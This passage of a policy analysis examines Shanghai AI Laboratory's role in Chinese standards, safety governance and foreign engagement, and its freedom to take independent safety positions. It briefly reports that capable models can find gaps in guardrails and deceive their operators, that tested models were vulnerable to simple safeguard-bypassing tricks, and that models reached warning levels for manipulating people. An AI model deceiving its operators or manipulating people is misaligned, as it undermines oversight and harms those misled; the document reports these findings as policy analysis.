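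MERICS credits the laboratory with leading this kind of work but does not name a committee or a standard. The laboratory may have joined the four companies in leading the task force, or MERICS may have meant other standards. The laboratory was very likely involved in some way, since one drafting list includes the Innovation Center and Zhou is vice-chairman of the ministry's AI standardisation committee. How much of any standard the laboratory wrote is unconfirmed.

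The laboratory could help write a national standard for testing models. Such a standard needs questions, a scoring method and some protection against cheating, and the laboratory's researchers have worked on all three for their own benchmarks. They also have an interest in the result, because a standard that resembled their tests would suit their models. Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba have the same interest, so a drafting group with several rival developers is probably safer than one the laboratory runs alone.

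In a table of tasks for the city's AI standards, Shanghai's market regulator and economy commission say they will push local companies and public institutions to lead or join the writing of international, national and industry standards. Priorities include large models, AI agents and evaluation methods, and the city promises money from its science and industry funds. The laboratory could therefore do standards work for a national ministry and receive city support for it.

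### The cybersecurity association's committee

In October 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China set up a committee on AI security governance. It first met in Beijing on 12 October, and its task is to find a model of security governance that supports the Chinese AI industry, according to Global Times' *China’s cyber security association sets up special committee to bolster AI research* (2023). The association is formally a membership body, but it is supervised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued the generative AI rules that summer.

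It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory helped to found the committee, with Tencent and others, or what it has contributed since. Membership would give its researchers a channel to the regulator that approves their public services, and would give the regulator a source of advice on how models fail. A committee of this kind cannot make rules, so its influence depends on whether officials take up its proposals.

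### Conferences and dialogues

The laboratory's work for the state is most visible at WAIC, where its launches and research fill part of the programme. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI models. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models against that framework.

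AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on risks such as strategic deception and help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the British AI safety institute's evaluation software. The article also judges Chinese safety work far less mature than American and British work, so the laboratory stands out mainly by Chinese standards.

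Beijing has since given the conference more weight. Xi Jinping attended for the first time in July 2026, a day after representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*. Any role for the laboratory in the new organisation is unconfirmed.

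The laboratory also helped start a smaller forum, the West Bund Dialogue on AI safety and governance. A leaflet from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, dated 4 July 2024, lists seven founding bodies, including the university, the laboratory, the Internet Society of China and the government of Xuhui District. Another 22 university departments and research groups joined them, including the research arms of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime. They promised to share knowledge of safety risks and to promote "domestic action" and "international dialogue". The laboratory was therefore organising a policy forum jointly with the local government.

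### Science alliances and research grants

Shanghai made AI for science formal policy in December 2024, when the municipal government published a plan called "Modeling Shanghai". The plan lists it as one of five fields where the city wants new productivity tools, alongside autonomous driving and embodied AI. In September 2025 the laboratory launched an AI for science alliance with more than ten research institutes, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025). The members plan to work together on biomanufacturing, quantum technology, brain science, chemical materials, and climate and energy.

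The alliance's budget and full membership are not public. The alliance probably gives the laboratory's platforms their first users and the city a visible result of its plan. Outlook Weekly wrote in 2026, in the article that Fudan University republished, that Shanghai was using the laboratory's Qomolangma programme to build a national hub for AI in science. This is the closest official media come to describing the laboratory as the city's instrument in a particular field.

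In October 2025, STCSM approved 21 projects in that year's grant competition and awarded them 9.75 million yuan from the city treasury. Both figures match the maximum for first-stage grants in the original call, so STCSM and the laboratory appear to have filled every place. The winners include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Work started in November, four months later than planned.

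STCSM issued the award notice in its own name, so the department commits the money, although the laboratory negotiates the terms. This is the most clearly documented of the laboratory's state functions.

### China's answer to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England. China took part in the summit but launched its counterpart only in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), the association's website described it as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad.

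The association has eight members. The table draws on DigiChina's list and on the fuller account in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

| Member | Type of institution | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | The association's address and telephone number, and several of its best-known experts |
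| Peking University | University in Beijing | Unclear |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Model evaluations and a major annual conference |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Model evaluations and voluntary safety commitments from Chinese AI companies |
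| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under the industry ministry | Probably coordination, as it already does for industry associations |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | New-type research institution | Co-host of the Paris launch |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | New-type research institution | Model evaluations |

As far as is known, none of the eight has formal authority over the others, but Tsinghua comes closest to leading the group. Its professors include Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group's most prominent spokesperson, Fu Ying, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua. The association's website lists Zhou among its leaders, but when DigiChina examined the site in early 2025, the site listed ten experts without giving any of them a role.

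Singer and colleagues argue that a network suited the central government because it did not have to choose a winner. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes Beijing and Shanghai each setting up a local safety body and competing for promotion to the national level. Neither body is on the network's list of members, so the safety laboratory that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city had announced in July 2024 did not get the national role. Shanghai AI Laboratory itself is a member, as are its competitors from Beijing.

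The government's role in the association is only partly clear. Fu has written that it was "established with government support", and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed this. In August 2025 IAPS added a note to the web page for its study *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that calls the association China's "official" counterpart to the foreign institutes. Yet by late 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff.

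That leaves the laboratory with little authority to speak for China. It can present its own test results to foreigners, and Zhou can appear under the association's name. But a promise to share dangerous findings or hold back a model would need the consent of a ministry or the Party leadership. A vice-minister of science and technology led the delegation that accepted the Bletchley declaration for China. Unless Beijing endorsed it, a foreign institute's agreement with the laboratory would be an agreement only with a well-connected research body.

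Foreign partners also have to read the association's founding document carefully, because its English and Chinese texts differ. The English text calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text mentions only giving early warning about such systems, not thresholds. An evaluator such as the laboratory could measure systems against a threshold, but a general duty to warn commits nobody to a number. The difference may just be loose translation, but it concerns the point that matters most to foreign safety institutes.

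### Contacts with foreign institutes

The association exists mainly for meetings abroad. According to Tsinghua University, Xue Lan chaired one whose participants included Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a Canadian initiative on global AI risks. Xue presented the association there as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative that China released in 2023. At WAIC in 2025, the association ran panels for Chinese and foreign experts on subjects such as risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements.

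Contacts between governments are more limited. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave. It is unconfirmed whether any foreign safety institute has run joint tests with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

MERICS supports European engagement with institutions like the laboratory, arguing that Europeans would learn from the contact and gain influence over AI governance. It says the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, lacks these institutions' technical depth. The argument is convincing on expertise but less so on influence, because European officials would be talking to researchers who cannot decide Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues offer a better reason for political optimism. In December 2024 an industry alliance under the Chinese industry ministry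 published safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that closely resembled the ones companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Chinese institutions can evidently adopt foreign ideas without a treaty, although AI Frontiers notes that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

### Police, surveillance and military work

It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory itself has worked for the police, surveillance agencies or the armed forces. The most useful indirect evidence is its high rating in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The study marked down Peng Cheng Laboratory for its military links, and would presumably have done the same here if its two researchers had known of any. However, they relied on open sources, and Chinese institutions rarely advertise military contracts.

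SenseTime's own record is far better documented. In October 2019, nine months before the laboratory's unveiling, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations to the list. American suppliers need a licence to sell to the foreign organisations on it. The US government accused the 28 of taking part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and SenseTime rejected the accusation. Given Tang's stake in SenseTime, a foreign partner in 2021 had good reason to ask what the company and the laboratory shared, but the listing is not evidence that the laboratory did surveillance work.

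CCID, which belongs to the same association as the laboratory, provides testing services to the military industry, but this is not evidence about the laboratory's own contracts. Any report of police or military work by a "Shanghai AI" institute needs checking against the Chinese name to confirm which institute was involved.

The smaller Intern-S2 is openly released, so a police supplier or an army research institute could build on it without telling the laboratory. The same is true of open models from American companies. The laboratory would differ from those companies if evidence showed that it had adapted a model for such a customer, trained the customer's staff or accepted money for the work.

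### American blacklists

Shanghai AI Laboratory does not appear to be on the Entity List, and no known rule adds it by name. A listing of the Innovation Center under its own name, or an addition since the summer of 2026, would be easy to miss, but the U.S. government's consolidated list would show either one.

The laboratory's absence from the US Entity List is weak evidence that Washington considers it harmless. The US government added organisations to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). Koren and Spicher connect the wider easing of export controls to the trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025. During those months, trade policy could have kept an organisation off the list even if it worried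 American officials.

Before the pause, the United States had already put institutions much like the laboratory on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng Laboratory and Ji Hua Laboratory in January. A round in March added more than 50 Chinese organisations, including BAAI. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that BAAI called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington reverse it. For organisations added by a September 2025 rule, every item under American export law requires a licence, and officials refuse applications by default. A listing on those terms would cut the laboratory off from American equipment and commercial software much more completely than the general chip controls do.

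SenseTime's listing does not extend to the laboratory through ownership. In September 2025 the US government widened the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations own at least half. After the October truce it suspended this rule for a year, so the rule could return in late 2026. But the laboratory is probably a public institution, which has no shares for SenseTime to own.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (June 2026) includes Baidu, Alibaba and 360, three of the four companies that the industry ministry's institute chose to lead work on the large-model standard. The department listed Alibaba based only on an indirect affiliation with the state's asset regulator and an affiliation with the industry ministry. The laboratory's standards work might count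 as a similar affiliation. However, the law covers businesses that provide commercial services or make or export goods, and that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, which fits a research institute in Shanghai poorly.

It is unconfirmed how universities outside China handle these ties. Their export-control staff normally check a partner against the Entity List first, so an unlisted laboratory is easier to work with than BAAI. A listing does not forbid joint papers or conversations, but AI Frontiers notes that the boundaries are unclear on a subject as technical as AI and that cautious people stay away. American legislators have also proposed restricting AI research with China whether or not the Chinese partner is on any list.

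### Engagement or restriction

One argument for engaging with the laboratory is that a dangerous model could come from China as easily as from anywhere else. Some of its staff test for such dangers and have already used British software to do so. Foreign evaluators who compare methods with them might find errors in their own tests, and would learn early what Chinese researchers consider alarming. Refusing contact would not slow the laboratory's model-building much, since it already has access to open models and public research.

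Those who favour restriction worry that technical cooperation could improve capabilities with military uses. The concern is reasonable because the laboratory trains models as well as tests them, and because a state body cannot credibly promise not to share what it learns with other parts of the state. Its national tasks, if it has any, may be secret. A partner also gives the laboratory some prestige, which Beijing can use to present itself as a responsible power even if Chinese developers do not change their behaviour.

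These objections apply most strongly to joint model training, chip transfers, and staff exchanges in which visitors work on unpublished systems, and much less to comparing published tests or agreeing on what an evaluator should report. It therefore seems reasonable for foreign institutes to work with the laboratory on evaluation methods but refuse to help it build models.

Biological weapons are a difficult exception even within testing. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains questions that point towards the hardest steps, and sometimes contains the answers. British and American evaluators keep much of that material private, but they could still describe their method and summarise their results for the laboratory, and ask for the same in return.

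## How free it is to take its own positions on AI safety

A researcher at the laboratory can warn in public that humans may lose control of AI, because Xi Jinping has given the same warning. Criticising a settled national policy, disclosing classified work or attending a foreign meeting without permission would be much riskier. Within these limits, the laboratory has published a good deal on AI safety since 2024. Comparing its publications with official texts from the same period can show whether it has ever taken a position before the government did, or one that opposed the government's.

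### Secrecy and publication

China's legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective that May, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). Article 2, as translated in Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. A warning about AI, or a test of a model that anyone can download, is therefore not a state secret unless an authorised body has classified it.

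The State Council's rules for implementing the State Secrets Law followed in September 2024. According to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024), bodies with the power to classify must keep a list of their secret matters and update it promptly. The rules also tightened the management of staff before, during and after posts that involve secrets. China Daily reported that the rules describe how leaks happen in public institutions and call for strict checks on people who do confidential work. It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory does classified research, but any national tasks could bring some of its staff under these controls.

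The revised law also requires institutions to protect "work secrets" (工作秘密), information that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. This category probably matters more for safety research than state secrets do. An evaluator that found a serious weakness in a Chinese company's model could treat the finding as a work secret, and outsiders would not know the result existed.

Chinese institutions also commonly review papers for secrecy before staff submit them. Under State Council measures from 2018, scientists who have to send a foreign journal data produced with government money must first give the data to their own institution. The Data Security Law of 2021 added controls on exporting "important data", which ministries and regions define for their own fields. None of this prevents a paper on AI risk, and the laboratory's researchers regularly publish in English. But their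 employer can stop a paper without giving a public reason.

The best-known case of central control over Chinese research papers concerned the coronavirus. In April 2020, two Chinese universities, one of them Fudan in Shanghai, posted notices on their websites that papers on the origin of the virus needed approval from the central government. They soon took the notices down. The requirement covered one subject during an emergency, and it is unconfirmed whether AI papers have ever needed similar approval.

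### Discipline over public comments

China has national disciplinary rules for the staff of public institutions, which Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics circulated to its own staff in November 2023. Article 2 makes managers subject to two chapters of the Law on Governmental Sanctions for Public Employees. Those chapters cover remarks that damage the Party's leadership or the country's reputation, with penalties up to dismissal. If the laboratory is a public institution, Zhou would probably count as a manager and be subject to those chapters, whether or not he belongs to the Party.

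Party members face stricter rules. The current disciplinary regulations, which the Beijing Municipal Government has published online, took effect in January 2024. Four articles bear on scientists who speak about policy:

- Under Article 60, members who publicly advocate their own position on a major policy question reserved for the central leadership face a serious warning or the loss of their Party posts. In serious cases the Party can expel them.
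- Under Article 64, members who organise lectures or forums against the Party's major policies face expulsion if the effects are serious. Anyone who knowingly supplies the money, materials or venue can also face punishment.
- Article 72 provides for the expulsion of members who publish articles, speeches or declarations abroad that oppose the Party and government.
- Article 73 covers words and conduct in dealings with foreigners that have a very bad political effect and harm the dignity or interests of the Party and state.

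The same regulations contain a ban on "improperly discussing" (妄议) the central leadership's major policies.

Article 60 is probably the most important of these for an AI scientist. The decision whether to slow China's AI development almost certainly belongs to the central leadership, so a Party member who campaigned for a national pause would be at risk even if he never criticised the Party. Asking companies to spend more on safety is much less dangerous because it doesn't challenge national policy. Whether Zhou is a Party member is unconfirmed.

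Soochow University has used two anonymised cases to teach its staff about the rules. In the first, a lecturer joined a research project in 2013 and attended secrecy training. He then wrote a classified paper on an internet-connected computer and emailed partner institutions an outline of it and a confidential project agreement. State officials intercepted the email. The university gave him a formal demerit, barred him from classified projects for five years and made him criticise himself before the whole laboratory. The head of the laboratory had to write a self-criticism.

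The second lecturer went to a conference in Canada and gave a talk in February 2020 without his university's approval, when it had asked staff to postpone foreign travel. He told the university that he was in China. He could leave because he had not returned his passport after an earlier private trip.

These cases are evidence of how closely universities can supervise contact with outsiders and how a manager can share the blame for a subordinate's mistake, but neither man got into trouble for an opinion. It is unconfirmed whether anyone at the laboratory has been disciplined for a public statement.

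### Permission to travel

For years Beijing has required some prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies to get approval before going abroad. In May 2026 officials were extending the requirement to leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials chose people by how important their work was to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

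By September, some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover people whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

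A senior scientist at a state laboratory is an obvious candidate for such controls, though no published list includes the laboratory's staff. Officials let some of them speak abroad before the 2026 restrictions. Zhou gave a special report at a meeting on AI safety in Venice in September 2024, and his colleague Lu Chaochao joined a panel on AI risks at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). If a speaker from the laboratory now withdrew from a foreign meeting, the organisers might never learn whether the reason was a busy schedule or a lack of permission.

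### The laboratory's statements and official policy

To tell whether the laboratory takes its own positions or repeats policy, it helps to ask whether the laboratory took a position before officials did, whether it has ever opposed a policy, and whether it has published results that reflect badly on Chinese models, including its own. The table lists its main statements on safety alongside the closest official texts.

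| Date | The laboratory | Official line at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Zhou complains that safety gets about 1% of investment and proposes the "AI-45° law" | Two weeks later, the Party's Third Plenum calls for a system of AI safety supervision |
| September 2024 | Zhou speaks at the Venice dialogue with foreign scientists | A national AI safety governance framework includes the risk that AI could seize control from humans |
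| December 2024 | Researchers publish the AI-45° law as a paper | No new text |
| July 2025 | The laboratory and Concordia AI publish a risk framework and test report | In April, a Politburo study session had called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| 17 July 2026 | Zhou says that people should not hand over decisions to AI faster than they can verify it | Xi says on the same day that AI must always stay under human control |
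| 19 July 2026 | A newspaper publishes Zhou's comparison of AI governance to climbing a mountain | In May, a Shanghai Party official had described innovation and security governance as advancing "in parallel" |

### Who spoke first

In his WAIC speech in July 2024, Zhou complained that only 1% of investment went to AI security or put safety first, far less than the resources going into talent, computing power and commercial products. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes the figure without a source. According to MERICS, he also compared AGI to nuclear fusion and described safety as a global public good.

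Premier Li Qiang had also raised AI's risks at the conference where Zhou spoke. The Belt and Road Portal reported that Li mentioned law, security, employment and ethics, and that Zhou mentioned data leaks, copyright, disinformation, bias and jobs. Li also wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, according to Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). Zhou's list of risks was therefore conventional. His complaint about spending was more pointed, since neither that month's Shanghai Declaration nor the Third Plenum's resolution contained a figure for safety investment.

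Zhou's speech came two weeks before the plenum but did not necessarily influence it. Party officials had been drafting the resolution for more than half a year. China's 2023 rules on generative AI had already given equal weight to development and security, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of that October included the principle that AI should stay under human control.

Zhou's own contribution was the AI-45° law, which holds that AI should progress along a 45-degree line on a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. According to Xinhua Silk Road, development may leave the line temporarily but should not stay below or above it for long. Staying below it means that performance is advancing faster than safety, while staying above it, in Zhou's view, would hold back development and industrial use.

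The law cannot work as a precise limit until someone decides how to measure both axes. Suppose a model's safety and performance scores both rise from 40 to 60, so it moves along the 45-degree line. If an evaluator then doubles the number of points on the performance scale, the same progress has an angle of only about 27 degrees. Two honest researchers could disagree about whether a model was dangerously far below the line just because they chose different scales.

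The laboratory's safety centre and Tsinghua University developed the idea in a 2024 position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. Its keywords include "Crippled AI", which probably refers to systems whose safety lags behind their ability. The paper groups research into layers modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from noticing patterns to asking what would have happened otherwise. It also describes five levels of trustworthiness, in perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. This framework is more detailed than the official formula of balancing development and security, but the underlying idea is the same.

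The 2025 risk framework is a more likely case of the laboratory getting ahead of policy. It set "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The Politburo had asked for risk warning systems three months earlier, but in general terms. Officials added a principle about preventing loss of control to China's national framework when they revised it in September 2025, two months after the laboratory published its own framework. Whether the drafters used the laboratory's work is unconfirmed, and the first national framework had already mentioned the danger. Still, the laboratory seems to have gone further than officials by turning a general worry into thresholds for particular risks.

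Zhou made a similar refinement when he closed the main forum at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Jiemian News reported his view that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot take on their responsibility, so they should never hand over agency faster than they can verify AI. Xi's opening speech at the same conference, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), had called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Zhou's condition is more specific, because it gives a reason to delay a particular system. But a director speaking on the day of Xi's visit must have known roughly what officials expected, and he said nothing that conflicted with Xi's speech.

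His remarks to Fan and Jiang that week were closer to a restatement of what Party leaders had already said. He said people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he preferred to compare them to a climb, in which each step up needs a safe foothold. In his view, nobody should ignore danger to reach the top or stand still for the sake of safety. The climbing image was new, but a leading Shanghai Party official had made the same point in the Outlook Weekly article that Fudan University republished in May, and Xi had wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability".

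Zhou did draw his own distinction between two kinds of risk. As a tool, AI can help attackers break into computers and defenders repair them. As a "cognitive subject", it may develop in ways nobody can predict. He compared it to a tiger cub that is charming when small but may later turn on people.

### Disagreement with policy

Open models are the issue on which the laboratory has most clearly distanced itself from official enthusiasm. Xi's speech encouraged open source. On the same day, the laboratory ran a forum at WAIC, under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology, where foreign speakers discussed the dangers of releasing models openly. Long Yun (龙云) and Wang Chun (王春) covered it for Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher who favours openness, acknowledged that some knowledge becomes more dangerous when it spreads. Sören Mindermann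 of Cambridge University proposed removing the most dangerous pandemic-related knowledge from training data, because it is hard to remove from a model after training. He also wanted cloud companies to check users' identities before giving them access to high-risk abilities.

Chinese speakers at the forum criticised current safety practice too. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, said that adding patches and guardrails to a finished model no longer worked, since a model that can reason and use tools can find the gaps and deceive its operators. Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, wanted systems that dare not do harm, cannot do harm and do not want to. He said most work had got no further than the first. He made this criticism in very official language, closely following a Party slogan about corruption.

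The laboratory deserves some credit for giving these speakers a stage, but it did not make their arguments itself. When Fan and Jiang asked Zhou about open and closed models, he said that both had value and that companies should choose according to their business. He was less enthusiastic about open source than Xi, but this was hardly opposition, and the laboratory continues to release its own models.

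In the same interview, Zhou praised China's leadership for its consistency in balancing development and safety. He contrasted this with the two American parties, which keep reversing each other's policies, and with Europe's disagreements. None of his dated statements on safety opposes a Chinese policy.

The laboratory's response to the 2026 calls to slow AI development would be a natural test of its freedom. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called in September for slower development so that safeguards could catch up. It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory has replied. Zhou spoke at the Pujiang Innovation Forum on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, so his speech was probably not a reply. In the version that 上海科技 published, he said that human minds, curiosity and values should always set the direction of scientific exploration. He also called an "autonomous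 evolution flywheel" one of three keys to combining AI and science. He plainly wants AI to improve itself through research, under human direction.

The Chinese company Huawei did respond. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese developers might lack the computing power to notice the risks that American companies had reported, and might have to speed up before they could. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report, describes China's general approach as rapid deployment combined with mandatory standards and security assessments, including a standard for AI agents that officials are drafting. Xu's advice is hard to reconcile with Zhou's rule, since a developer who speeds up to discover new risks may well hand power to AI before anyone can verify it.

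Zhou's principle could support a slowdown. If safety lags behind performance, as he said in 2024, AI could return to the 45-degree line through faster progress on safety or slower progress on performance. In the speeches and interviews described here, he asks only for faster progress on safety. That may be his honest view, because he also thinks that standing still is a mistake, but it is also the only one of the two options that requires no change in national policy.

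### What silence can show

The laboratory's main statements on safety do not criticize censorship, state surveillance or military AI. These are large omissions for an institution that studies AI's harms. Its FLAMES test scores models on legality and traditional values but does not address who defines them.

Silence alone is weak evidence of suppression. The laboratory's researchers may agree with the government, consider such questions outside their expertise, or avoid the subject because they expect trouble, even if nobody has warned them. They may also have objected in private reports to officials, a normal channel for Chinese experts. Technical institutes in other countries rarely criticise their governments' surveillance either. If, for illustration, 95 out of 100 such institutes would stay silent when free to speak, and all 100 would when not free, silence would raise the odds of suppression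 by only about 5%.

Better evidence would be a paper that an author withdrew after an official complaint, drafts from before and after an internal review, or a former employee's account. Such evidence would be hard to find because, under the rules on speech, anyone who supplied it from inside China would be taking a risk. The absence of documented cases is therefore also weak evidence of freedom.

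### Unfavourable results for Chinese models

The laboratory does better on publishing unwelcome results. In 2023 its researchers introduced FLAMES, a test of safety and values in Chinese. They ran it on 17 Chinese and foreign models and reported that all of them did fairly badly. Claude, an American model, came first, giving harmless answers about 63% of the time.

The 2025 risk report was more reassuring in that no model crossed a red line. But most models reached the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the team could not rule out a similar level of risk for help with biological and chemical weapons. The tests included Chinese models, so some of these warnings almost certainly applied to them.

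State media have also reported failures by AI models. Xinhua Silk Road described students from three Shanghai universities attacking popular language models at the laboratory with trick questions. When asked to describe the "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, the models failed to notice that no such desert exists. Azkaban is the prison in the Harry Potter novels. The models also failed to identify safety risks in other questions. The article does not name them.

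The same article reports that the laboratory's safety testing platform has tested nearly a hundred large models from industries including manufacturing, finance, media and education. A medical testing centre that the laboratory leads has evaluated 17 participating institutions. It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory has published results for each of these models. Keeping them private would be normal, because companies are more willing to submit a model if poor results won't be made public. But private results help only the developer and perhaps the regulator, and hospitals and the public cannot use them to compare products.

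The laboratory has reported that language models in general give dangerous answers, but it discloses less about its own systems. Its published comparisons for Intern-S2, its latest model, include no safety scores, so outsiders can't learn from the laboratory how often that model gives dangerous answers.

### Expert body or voice of the state

MERICS sees the laboratory mainly as a body of experts with real influence. It calls Zhou an advocate of strong safety guardrails and says state-backed laboratories like his are frontrunners in AI development and "increasingly in governance". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* and Concordia AI take a similar view. Concordia AI brought Zhou together with Yoshua Bengio and other foreign and Chinese experts at a safety forum in July 2024. It later published the risk framework with the laboratory, so it has a stake in the laboratory's reputation.

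The technical work supports this reading. Testing 17 models and giving most of them a failing grade goes beyond repeating a slogan about balance. Developers can use the thresholds in the risk framework even if no ministry adopts them.

Much of the evidence for the opposite reading, that the laboratory is a voice of state policy, comes from Chinese state media. Xinhua Silk Road presents the AI-45° law as one of "China's solutions", an example of "Oriental philosophy" and a Chinese contribution to global governance. Zhou's praise of the leadership in July 2026 fits this reading well. So does its setting, the World AI Conference, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes as a crucial venue for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model for global AI development". American officials come close to this reading in practice. They put BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory on the Entity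 List, which suggests they do not treat a research body's technical work as proof of distance from the state.

The two readings differ mainly over what the laboratory's agreement with the government means. Chinese leaders may have adopted the experts' worries, or the experts may be free to discuss only the worries that leaders have adopted. Warning about AI is certainly not dissent in China now. In the state newspaper Global Times, the chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company said that some models had already shown the ability to carry out attacks autonomously (*Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, 2026). A much better test than loss of control would be a subject on which leaders had a settled view and the laboratory's researchers had strong evidence against it.

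### Government institutes and company laboratories elsewhere

Governments in democracies also redirect their safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a way to stop safety being used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and wanted the centre to assess both American and foreign AI systems.

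Neither institute would rate well on freedom to oppose government policy. The British institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants who may not campaign against ministers. Its freedom to publish also has limits. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing their safeguards, but it identified them only by colours. Later that year the British and American institutes published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Shanghai laboratory has been at least as open about foreign models, but somewhat less open about companies in its own city.

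The American centre also shows how political direction can shape an accurate result. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. The tests may have been sound, but Lutnick had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Foreigners have reason to be equally cautious about a Chinese state laboratory's comparison of Chinese and American models.

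Company laboratories have more freedom than state ones to oppose the government. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Trump administration supported. In 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development that would have affected his own company. The director of a Chinese state laboratory would probably not expect to keep his job if he published either argument about Chinese policy.

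But companies restrict speech in other ways. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped after journalists reported the practice. Companies also choose which tests of their own models to publish. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, but it will still decide which behaviour qualifies.

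The largest difference is how easily people outside the institutions can challenge government decisions. When Kyle narrowed the British institute's work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, publicly criticised him for abandoning the study of bias. Journalists could ask him about it, and members of parliament could demand an explanation. Shanghai officials could end a line of safety research at the laboratory by not renewing its funding, without announcing it, and the people best placed to object would mostly be subject to the same disciplinary rules as the laboratory's staff.
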